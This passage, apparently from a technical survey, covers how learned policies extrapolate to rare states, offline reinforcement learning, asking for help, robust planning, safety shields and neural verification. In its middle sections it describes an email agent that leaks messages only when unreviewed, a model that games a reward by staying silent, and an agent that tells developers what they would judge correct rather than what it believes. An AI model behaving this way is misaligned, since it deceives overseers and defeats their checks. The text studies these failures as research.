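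Outputs do not drift toward the constant when an unfamiliar input strongly activates the directions that the weights respond to. Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to mislead the network, do this by design. In Kang and colleagues' test, these inputs produced larger features than normal images did, and outputs further from the constant. It can also happen by accident, as when a network that estimated people's ages gave higher estimates as speckled noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

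A developer can choose what the constant is. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each of ten labels and for abstaining, with +1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Any fixed label is right for one image in ten, so its average reward is

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5.$$

The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward will abstain more often as its predictions drift towards those values. The agent did this when it was shown increasingly noisy pictures of cars. An ordinary classifier did about as well on familiar images but almost never abstained on unfamiliar ones, because "abstain" was never the correct label in its training data. The agent's behavior depends on the rewards. If the reward for a wrong label were −0.1, guessing would earn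 +0.01 on average, and the same drift would make the agent guess.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to a policy that acts over many steps, and Kang and colleagues left that question for later work. A cloned driving policy that drifted in this way would fall back on the most common recorded actions, which mostly means driving straight on at an ordinary speed. That is harmless on an empty road but very dangerous in front of a flooded underpass. The policy's errors could also compound, as in behaviour cloning.

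Not all networks drift to a constant. Many common networks are made of straight-line pieces, and beyond the training data they can continue the last piece. Suppose such a network has learned braking distances at speeds up to 60 km/h. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a straight line continued from 60 gives only about three quarters of the true distance at 120. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that both patterns occur. Some networks tend towards a constant because probabilities cannot grow without limit, normalisation layers keep features bounded, and high-dimensional inputs favour it, while others continue the last piece. Neither pattern recovers the true rule, and the paper considers the constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling output than an absurd one.

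Under the right assumptions, extrapolation can be accurate as well as predictable. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies how far beyond the training region a learner can predict stably when the true function is extremely smooth. Its guarantees depend on which inputs can occur in use but not on how often they occur, which makes them well suited to rare states. But good driving policies are often not smooth. For example, at some distance from an obstacle, the right action jumps from braking to swerving.

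### What scale and pretraining have changed

As of 2024, the evidence for regular extrapolation came from linear systems, small controllers and networks that made one prediction at a time. Since then, robotics groups have tested large policies on scenes and tasks absent from training. Many of these policies are *vision-language-action models*, which developers build by taking a network already trained on images and text from the internet and training it further on robot demonstrations.

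Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is one of the more rigorous comparisons of pretrained policies with policies of the same design that learned each task from scratch. The team pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on individual tasks. Evaluators in the real-world trials did not know which policy they were watching. Of 16 simulated tasks included in pretraining, the pretrained policy was clearly better on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 under altered ones, so pretraining helped more when the states were less familiar. Success still fell on most tasks when conditions changed.

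One odd failure also shows that a robot's default action is hard to infer from its behaviour. When the task was to turn a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 runs under normal conditions, but it did not freeze under altered ones.

More training data helps too. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested robots on 100 tasks with scenes, lighting and objects kept out of training. Increasing the data from 300 to 30,000 hours raised success on its main robot from 17.1% to 44.1%, though computing power wasn't held constant, so data alone may not account for all of the gain. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the hours of first-person human video in pretraining, from 100 up to 50,000 hours. In *SWAM* (2026), a policy without such broad pretraining never succeeded in real-world tests. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) found that the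 amount of data mattered more than model size.

These gains seem to come partly from broader coverage in the training data rather than from networks extending what they learned. In the GE-Act tests, success with a skill closely followed the hours of training data for that skill (a correlation of 0.80). The robot had 824 hours of wiping data and succeeded in 77% of wiping trials, but it had only 65 hours of data for sweeping, a very similar motion, and succeeded in 3%. However, a second robot that supplied less than 2% of the data also improved. Six groups of skills had under two hours of data each from that robot, and five of them went from no successes to some as the shared data grew. The review *Physical AI* (2026), which notes that controlled studies of scaling are still rare, describes work on robot grippers in which performance in new places improved with the number of different places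 and objects in training. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same places did not improve it further.

The most striking successes involve whole tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that folded a T-shirt on a robot for which it had no laundry training data. It did about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot remotely. The policy had seen laundry folding on other robots, so only the combination of task and robot was new. With training sets this broad, it is increasingly hard to say which situations are new.

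Results from benchmarks that change one thing at a time are less encouraging. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies with the same architecture, only one of which had been through large-scale robot pretraining. The pretraining raised average success on one-armed tasks from 22.8% to 31.7% but made no real difference on two-armed ones (30.4% without it, 29.6% with it). The best fine-tuned policy's success rate on two-armed tasks was 68.7% when the tasks were familiar and 18.6% when they involved new categories of object. GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model that controlled the robot without fine-tuning, went from 41.2% to 52.4% on the same two sets, so the tasks with new objects were not simply harder. The fine-tuned policies seem to lack a broad knowledge of objects, which general pretraining can supply. GPT-6.1-Sol was, however, poor at passing objects from hand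 to hand.

How well a policy generalizes also depends on what is unfamiliar about the state. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks nearly collapsed when objects moved or the task changed slightly. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested different kinds of change separately, and one well-known policy succeeded in 93% of trials with new backgrounds but only 32% with a new starting pose for the robot. The method in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gained 8 percentage points under new camera angles but only 0.3 under new starting poses, where it still succeeded less than 37% of the time. A new background leaves the correct movement unchanged, so a network only has to ignore it. A new pose calls for a movement that the demonstrations may never have included, which makes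 it the closest of these changes to a rarely visited state.

### What scored behaviour cannot certify

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) gives an argument that applies at any scale. An episode is *scored* if its record feeds into training, an evaluation or a decision about deployment. Any training objective depends only on behaviour in scored episodes, so it gives the same value to two policies that behave identically in all of them, however much they differ elsewhere.

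Baum and colleagues give the example of an email agent that must never disclose private messages. One version always complies, while another complies when someone is reviewing its traffic but forwards a message when review stops and a negotiation has stalled. The two behave identically in every scored episode. A developer cannot solve this by disguising tests as ordinary use, because a test whose result counts is itself a scored episode. Baum and colleagues conclude that behaviour outside scored episodes gets no training signal and that inductive bias alone determines it. They leave open which version this bias favours. A preference for simple policies favours the agent that always complies, since it does not need to check for reviewers, but a preference for reusing abilities from pretraining could favour the other.

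The logic is sound, but training still affects behavior in episodes that provide "no training signal." The same weights produce a network's actions in scored and unscored episodes, so every update from a scored episode also changes what the network would do in unscored ones. The two email agents score the same on the objective, but training may reliably produce one of them rather than the other.

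Researchers can study which one it produces. Razin and colleagues did so by proof for linear systems. Others keep the task fixed and change one part of the design. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses a robot's movements relative to a local frame of reference, which the policy infers from what it observes, instead of relative to the room. If the gripper and the cup both start 10 centimetres further left, the movement ends at a different point in room coordinates but is unchanged in suitable local coordinates. With local coordinates, success under new starting poses reached 66%. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared its policy with a similar one that also used a frozen pretrained network. Rewording the instructions didn't lower the new policy's performance at all but lowered the other's by more than 56 percentage points.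 The paper attributes the difference to how the pretrained network's output reaches the part that chooses actions, not to the network itself.

In a follow-up, *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) reply that a better inductive bias may influence the outcome, but that nobody can check the result where nothing is scored. This objection is hard to answer when a state is unfamiliar precisely because nobody is watching. It is easier to answer for a car at a flooded underpass, because the water is the same whether or not anyone records the trip. A developer can leave floods out of training, flood a test track, and see what the car does.

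For kinds of state that nobody has thought of, the developer has to argue by analogy that the network will probably handle them because it handled the kinds left out of training. If it handled all 20 of those kinds, the 95% upper limit on the share of kinds it would fail on is still about 14%. That figure assumes that the kinds the developer thought of are representative of the kinds nobody thought of.

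## The view that a policy should avoid or hand over unfamiliar states

A developer who cannot show that a network extrapolates well can try to make it extrapolate less. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and then finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase might be bad, harmless or even desirable. The training data fit all three possibilities, so even a better algorithm could not tell from them which is true. On the cautious view, the robot shouldn't guess. Its training should keep it close to what the data cover, or it should notice that something is unfamiliar and stop or ask someone.

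The case for staying close to the data is clearest in offline reinforcement learning, where one wrong estimate can distort the estimates for states that the data cover well.

### How a wrong guess spreads

Offline algorithms usually estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. Each recorded step consists of a state, an action, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Training moves the estimate for that step towards the target

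$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Using one estimate to train another is called *bootstrapping*. This causes a problem because the maximum is over every action available in $s'$, including actions never taken there in the data.

In an invented example, a car is approaching a junction and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Drivers in the logs always braked at the junction, which is worth 10, and the network's estimate for braking is correct. None of them swerved, and the network estimates that swerving is worth 30 when it is really worth −50. One step earlier, the car can either continue to the junction, for a reward of 1, or turn into a side street, which is worth 15 in total.

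1. The maximum selects the bad guess, so the junction appears to be worth 30 instead of 10.
2. Bootstrapping passes the error back. Continuing to the junction now appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, although with braking it is worth only 10. If the step before that also has a reward of 1, its value rises from 14.5 to 26.2.
3. The policy ignores the side street, continues to the junction and swerves. Its actual return is 1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −44.
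4. An agent that collected its own data would swerve, crash and lower its estimate. The logs will never contain the swerve, so the estimate stays at 30.

This can happen even if the guesses aren't too high on average. If ten unrecorded actions are all worth 10, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, the highest of the ten guesses is 17.7 on average.

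Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this *extrapolation error* and demonstrated it on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They trained a standard algorithm separately on varied data from an agent that explored widely, on the experience of another agent that was learning at the same time, and on an expert's runs. In all three cases, the algorithm did significantly worse than the agent that supplied the data. Even the expert's data didn't help, because the algorithm soon learned to take actions that the expert never took.

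### Constraining actions and lowering values

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model learns which actions are likely in the data for a given state and samples several of them. A second network may adjust each sample slightly, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimated value. In the example, swerving would never be among the samples, so the junction would keep its correct value of 10. BCQ is equivalent to behaviour cloning if it uses one sample with no adjustment, and to ordinary Q-learning if samples and adjustments are unlimited.

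Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a finite environment without randomness, a simple version of BCQ does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the data. In simulation, BCQ matched or beat that policy on every task, and did much better on one where the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), lets the policy consider any action but lowers the estimated values of actions that the data lack. *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes out its update as

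$$\hat Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{s,a,s'\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal T}^{\pi}\hat Q_k(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

$D$ is the data set, $\beta$ is the policy that collected it, and $\mu$ is usually the policy in training. The squared term is the ordinary objective, which pulls each estimate towards its bootstrapped target, $\hat{\mathcal T}^{\pi}\hat Q_k$. The first term, weighted by $\alpha$, lowers the values of actions that $\mu$ chooses and raises those of actions in the data. While the policy swerves where the recorded drivers braked, CQL lowers the value of swerving and raises that of braking. Once the policy brakes as the drivers did, the two parts of the first term cancel.

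With a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value, but the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this penalty tends to make the estimate excessively low.

Both remedies mainly concern unfamiliar *actions* in familiar *states*. CQL's penalty uses only states from the data set, and BCQ's guarantee assumes a deterministic environment and a recorded starting state. If a gust of wind puts the machine in a state unlike those in the data, BCQ's generative model has to extrapolate like any other network.

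### Watching is not enough

According to the worked example, bootstrapping causes much of the problem. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with pairs of agents that learned Atari games. Both agents had the same architecture and trained on the same data in the same order, but only the active agent chose the actions that produced the data. The passive agent generally did much worse across 57 games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

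Ostrovski and colleagues then computed the passive agent's training targets from the active agent's estimates. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games. In a stricter test, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and continued learning from data that the frozen original generated. Its play collapsed even when it learned only to predict the returns the original had obtained, which involves no bootstrapping. Its predictions were good for the actions the original usually took but poor for other actions, and overestimating a few of those was enough to ruin its play.

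Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the problem, but the more basic cause is how the network extrapolates to actions that are rare in the data. The collapse also shows that a learner can drift away from the policy that generated its data even when it starts out identical to that policy. These agents lacked the explicit constraints that BCQ and CQL use to limit such drift. The result also fits the coverage view, since the gap shrank considerably when 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%.

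### Familiar states may already be solved

Later offline methods still maximise estimated value while staying near the data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked what still limits them. They measured how far a policy's actions were from those of a near-optimal expert in the training states, in held-out states from the same data set, and in the states the policy reached when it acted. They then let policies trained offline on six simulated tasks continue learning from their own experience. In many tasks, the first two errors stayed flat while the error in the states the policy reached went down. That error was also the best predictor of performance.

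So the policies had often already learned about as much as they could in familiar states, and their remaining mistakes were in new ones. More caution about actions in familiar states would not have fixed those mistakes. Park and colleagues found that data from an expert with random noise added to its actions generally gave better results than cleaner data, because the noise led to more varied states. They also improved performance on many tasks by adjusting each action at the moment of use:

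$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $\beta$ is a step size, and the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise its estimated value fastest. This adjustment relies on the value network in the states where a cautious designer would trust it least. A wrong adjustment in simulation only lowers the score, but with a surgical robot, the same average improvement might not justify an occasional serious error.

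### Staying close to an imitator

Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning usually take a similar precaution by penalising the new policy $\pi$ for diverging from a base policy $\beta$ that imitates human text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of $\pi(a)/\beta(a)$ over the actions $a$ that $\pi$ takes. On-policy distillation minimises the same quantity, with $\pi$ as the student and $\beta$ as the teacher. If $\beta$ gives an action zero probability, any policy that might take it has infinite divergence. But $\beta$ is only a model of the trusted agent, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that $\pi$ will avoid actions that agent would never take.

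Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the difference matters most in novel situations. Their ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted agent behaves and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be altered by adding the instruction "if event E happens, maximise reward from then on". If E has never happened, the altered hypothesis fits the data equally well. The imitator therefore cannot rule it out, and can only give it about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original, where Δ is the length in bits of the added instruction.

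If Δ were 20, the imitator would give the switch a probability of around one in a million. A policy that is certain to switch would then have a divergence from the imitator of about log(1,000,000) ≈ 14, and this would not grow however long the policy went on maximising reward. This holds even if the trusted agent would never act that way. More training data hardly helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

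The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training would find it, and no real network is an ideal Bayesian. The paper also reports an experiment in which a language model played a teacher and received more reward the more positive a simulated student's replies sounded. Its total KL divergence from the base model was limited to 10 in some runs and 20 in others. The model learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used most of the allowed divergence on the first few silences, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. A divergence of 10 is enough for a model to always produce a pattern that the base model would produce once in 22,000 times, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often.

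One proposed imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose three hypotheses put the probability of braking at 0.9, 0.6 and 1, and of swerving at 0.1, 0.4 and 0. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, never swerves, and asks for help with probability 0.4. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes an action that the trusted agent would never take. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic model, but it shows why staying close to a trusted policy may require a way to ask for help.

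### Learning when to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses an agent that is never reset and cannot undo a catastrophe. The agent cannot learn by trial and error, because an untried action might be catastrophic. At each step it can ask a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The aim is for the agent to be nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

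In general, an agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe if it asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps. The possible situations may fall into many small regions, each with its own right action, so that learning the right action in one region doesn't help in the others. The agent then has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long enough life a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

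Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. They also assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

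The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for the nearest state in which the mentor chose that action. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor. The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong predictions, and the threshold limits the added risk from each one to $L\varepsilon$.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Over $T$ steps, the number of questions and the total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of state dimensions, so the average of each per step tends to zero.

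Ignoring constants and logarithms, in one dimension with $T=10^8$ steps, the agent makes about 100 wrong predictions. Each adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1%, and the agent asks for help on about 1% of steps. With ten dimensions it would ask on about 43% of steps, and would need $10^{44}$ steps to bring that down to 1%. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the result is a proof of principle. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could improve the numbers considerably. Their agent also has to measure similarity perfectly and see the full state, which a car cannot do when a lorry hides a cyclist.

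### Caution in recent agents

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tested simpler forms of caution on trained agents. Plaut describes tests by Czempin and colleagues (2026) on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers let the agent hand control to an expert and compared ways of deciding when it should. Two of the simplest worked best. One asked the expert to take over when no action had a high probability, and the other asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Random asking works because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing, and so eventually asks. Several more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than picking levels at random, since moving a small coin changes what the agent should do but hardly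 changes the picture.

Plaut reports that Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) added an instruction for language-model agents to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment didn't compare this instruction with a prompt that simply urged the agents to be careful, so the option to quit may not account for all of the safety gain.

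Liaw and Plaut (2026) removed the mentor. Their agent can use its trained policy or abstain. To learn how far from familiar states the policy still works, it tests slightly less familiar states first. The proof assumes that abstaining always gives zero reward and that the agent's choices don't affect which states come next, but neither assumption holds for a car that stops in traffic.

### When every car asks at once

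During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for help, as the cautious view recommends, but too many did so at once, and some of the cars blocked the street. The trouble was not simply that they failed to recognise an unfamiliar state.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each of 1,000 cars normally asks for help once in 50 hours, and each answer takes one minute. One operator can handle the resulting 20 requests an hour. Now suppose that in a blackout each car reaches a dead signal every five minutes and asks for help at one in ten of them. The fleet then sends 1,200 requests an hour. Five operators can answer 300 an hour, so at first the number of waiting cars grows by 15 every minute.

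A guarantee like that of Plaut and colleagues limits how many questions one agent asks over its lifetime, but not how many agents ask at the same time. Plaut accepts that asking for help may become unworkable when there are too many agents per supervisor. He answers that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, and that an agent should act cautiously while it waits, perhaps by doing nothing. But a car that does nothing at a busy junction blocks traffic, possibly including fire engines. The fallback action is also part of the policy, and it has to be acceptable in whatever state the car is in when it stops.

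## The view that acceptable behaviour must be required in every state

A self-driving car that stops in front of a fire engine may have followed its fallback rule correctly. If a situation is rare enough, even a disastrous action barely lowers the average return, so training does little to discourage it. People who favour explicit requirements conclude that developers should separately specify what counts as acceptable in such situations, then train, constrain or check the policy until it complies.

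### What a requirement has to fix

"Behave safely in every state" is too vague to check. A developer might instead require that the car stop before the water's edge, with a probability of at least 99.9%, on any approach at up to 50 km/h to standing water deeper than 20 centimetres. This specifies which states are covered, what counts as acceptable action in them, and how reliably the policy must achieve it.

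The 99.9% probability could still mean two things. If it refers to approaches drawn at random from a simulator, a policy could pass while failing in every unlit underpass, as long as those made up less than 0.1% of the draws. The requirement would then average over situations again, though over a much smaller set. If each approach must separately have a 99.9% chance of success, the policy must meet that standard in every underpass and can fail only because of chance events such as sensor noise.

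### Near-optimal from every state

One formal version compares the policy with the best possible policy from each state in a chosen set $S_0$:

$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } s\in S_0.$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return when policy $\pi$ starts in state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return any policy could achieve from $s$.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes an *optimal* policy, which has the highest expected return for a given distribution of starting states, from a *uniformly optimal* policy, which has the highest expected return from every starting state. An optimal policy may act badly in states it never visits. If the numbers of states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known, a uniformly optimal policy always exists and standard algorithms find it, so in principle a policy can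 act well in rare states without acting any worse in common ones.

Exact optimisation would remove the flaw at the flooded underpass, but a very good approximation could leave it unchanged. If episodes start in state $s$ with probability $p_0(s)$ and the average shortfall is at most ε, the shortfall from $s$ can still be as large as $\varepsilon/p_0(s)$. For ε = 0.01 and $p_0(s)=10^{-6}$, that is 10,000, which is the size of the flaw.

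This standard makes sensible allowances for bad situations, since a car that is already skidding only has to do about as well as the best possible driver could from there. But nobody knows $V^*$ for city traffic, and any mistakes in the reward carry over to the standard.

### Planning for the worst plausible environment

In a *robust Markov decision process*, the developer replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal P$, which contains all the transition probabilities that seem plausible. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return in its worst environment:

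$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;R(\pi,P).$$

For a fixed policy, the worst-case return $v(s)$ from each state satisfies a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it:

$$v(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

Suppose a car is either on a dry road or at a flood, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Each step on the dry road has a reward of 1 and leads to the flood with probability $p$. At the flood, the car can turn back for a reward of 0 or drive on for a reward of −10. Either way, it is on the dry road at the next step.

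If $p=0$, the return from the dry road is 10 whatever the policy would do at a flood. Now let $p$ be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. Being at a flood is worse than being on a dry road, so the worst case is $p=0.1$. For a policy that turns back, the equations are

$$v(\text{dry})=1+0.9\,\big[0.9\,v(\text{dry})+0.1\,v(\text{flood})\big],\qquad v(\text{flood})=0.9\,v(\text{dry}),$$

which give $v(\text{dry})\approx9.17$. For a policy that drives on, the same calculation gives 0.92. The two policies were tied under the ordinary objective, but now turning back is clearly better.

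The robust objective weights the flood by its highest plausible probability, which may still be small. If $p$ can be at most 0.001, the two returns are 9.99 and 9.90, and imperfect training could easily miss the difference. A state that no environment in $\mathcal P$ ever reaches gets no weight.

The limit on $p$ might come from data. After 29 steps on a dry road without a flood, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is about 0.1, and after 3,000 steps it is about 0.001. Grand-Clément shows that if a set built from data has a 95% chance of containing the true environment, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of achieving its calculated worst-case return. This is because the true return cannot be lower than the minimum over the set when the set contains the true environment.

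The calculation is manageable because it treats the worst case in each state separately, an assumption called *rectangularity*. Real uncertainties are often linked, as when the same storm raises the risk of flooding on every street. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. There may also be no policy that is best from every starting distribution.

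Memory can also affect how well a policy does. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two possible environments, and the action that leads to a reward in one fails in the other. If γ is 0.9, the best a policy without memory can do is choose each action with equal probability, for a return of 2.37. A policy that remembers the result of its first choice can choose correctly from then on, for a return of 4.29.

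A developer who requires acceptable behaviour in every state also needs data about the states that the worst case leads to. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem in which the worst-case environment leads to states that never occur in the normal environment. Any algorithm that learns only by acting in the normal environment then has a total shortfall that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so more practice there does not solve the problem. Recorded data can also lack these states. For two-player games, *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to a measure of how poorly the data cover the states that robust play reaches.

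### Optimal under every shift

The most demanding version of this view covers every environment. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an agent *robustly capable* if its policy is optimal under every distributional shift, meaning every change to how the variables in its environment behave. In their example, an AI system uses a weather station's reports to answer questions about the weather, and the station's wind gauge jams at "no wind". A robustly capable system that learns of the fault stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

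This definition is idealised because the agent is given a description of the shift and returns a policy for it, whereas a deployed car usually has to discover the shift itself.

Even this standard leaves some behaviour open. Suppose the developers also ask an agent whether the sun was shining, which they cannot observe, so they cannot score the answer directly. One agent reports what it believes, and another predicts which answer the developers would judge correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy that accepts any robustly capable agent may produce the second agent, even if every judgement during training was right. Requiring acceptable behaviour in every environment does not help if the definition of acceptable behaviour leaves out what the developers care about.

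### Staying inside a safe set

Developers can also settle for preventing a particular kind of harm. They look for a set of safe states that is *invariant*, which here means that from every state in the set, some available action leads to another state in the set. A *barrier function* $B$ describes such a set by being zero or positive inside it and negative outside. A common condition is

$$\max_u B\big(f(x,u)\big)\ge(1-\alpha)\,B(x)\qquad\text{whenever } B(x)\ge0,$$

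where $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows from taking action $u$ in state $x$, and α is between 0 and 1. The machine may approach the edge of the set, but it always has an action that keeps it inside.

For a car at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from an obstacle, with a maximum braking deceleration of $b$, a suitable function is

$$B=d-\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

the distance left over after an emergency stop. At 20 metres per second and with $b=5$ m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 45 metres away, $B$ is 5.

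A *shield* is software that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would take the machine out of the safe set. Suppose the policy proposes to hold the car's speed for another half-second. The car would then be 35 metres away and need 40 metres to stop, so the shield brakes instead. After half a second of braking, the car is 35.6 metres away at 17.5 metres per second and needs 30.6 metres to stop, which leaves 5 metres to spare.

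This works however badly the network was trained, and it protects the car in unfamiliar states as well as familiar ones. But the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the car. On a wet road with $b=2.5$, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 80 metres, so a car 45 metres away was never safe. A shield of this kind also does not ensure that the car is useful, since a car parked across a junction satisfies it.

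A robust Markov decision process accounts for usefulness, but it still averages over chance within each environment, so a large enough reward can outweigh a small risk of disaster. A shield prevents the disaster as long as its model is correct.

### Checking a neural policy

According to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), industry widely relies on testing samples of states, which scales well but gives no formal guarantee. A range such as "40 to 60 metres away at 15 to 20 metres per second" contains infinitely many states, so a proof has to deal with all of them at once. Much recent work, as the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes, uses *reachability analysis*:

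1. The tool starts with a box of states, given by a range for each variable.
2. It calculates upper and lower limits on the network's action for all states in the box.
3. It combines these limits with a model of the machine to find a new box that must contain every possible next state.
4. It repeats this for each time step and checks whether any box overlaps the unsafe states.

If there is no overlap, the policy is safe when started from any state in the first box, at least in the model and for that number of steps. An overlap does not prove the policy unsafe, because the boxes are usually larger than they need to be. For example, if $x$ is between −1 and 1, then $x-x$ is always 0, but a method that treats the two terms as unrelated will put it between −2 and 2. The excess builds up from step to step. Tools reduce it by tracking how variables are related, or by splitting a box and checking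 the parts separately.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested such a tool on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. The tool verified the requirement in six of the eight problems where it holds, and calculated the reachable states in the four where it doesn't. It took half a second on an adaptive cruise control problem. None of the six tools in the comparison could handle a quadcopter with 12 state variables over 50 steps, or a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables.

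Network size also limits this kind of analysis. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at controllers with hundreds of neurons, whereas the planners it studies have millions. In its solution, the large planner proposes a path and a small, verified controller keeps the machine close to it. Statistical methods scale better but give weaker guarantees. A common one assumes that training and test data are interchangeable, which is often false when a policy's actions affect its next inputs.

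A barrier function can itself be a neural network, but someone then has to check that its condition holds throughout the safe set. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) checks the condition region by region and reports the share of the state space where it holds. Its method handles much larger networks than earlier ones based on general-purpose logic solvers.

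Stating the requirement may be the hard part for a policy that drives from camera images. Limits on distance and speed are easy to write down, but nobody has a formula that describes every image a flooded underpass could produce.

### What the rules say

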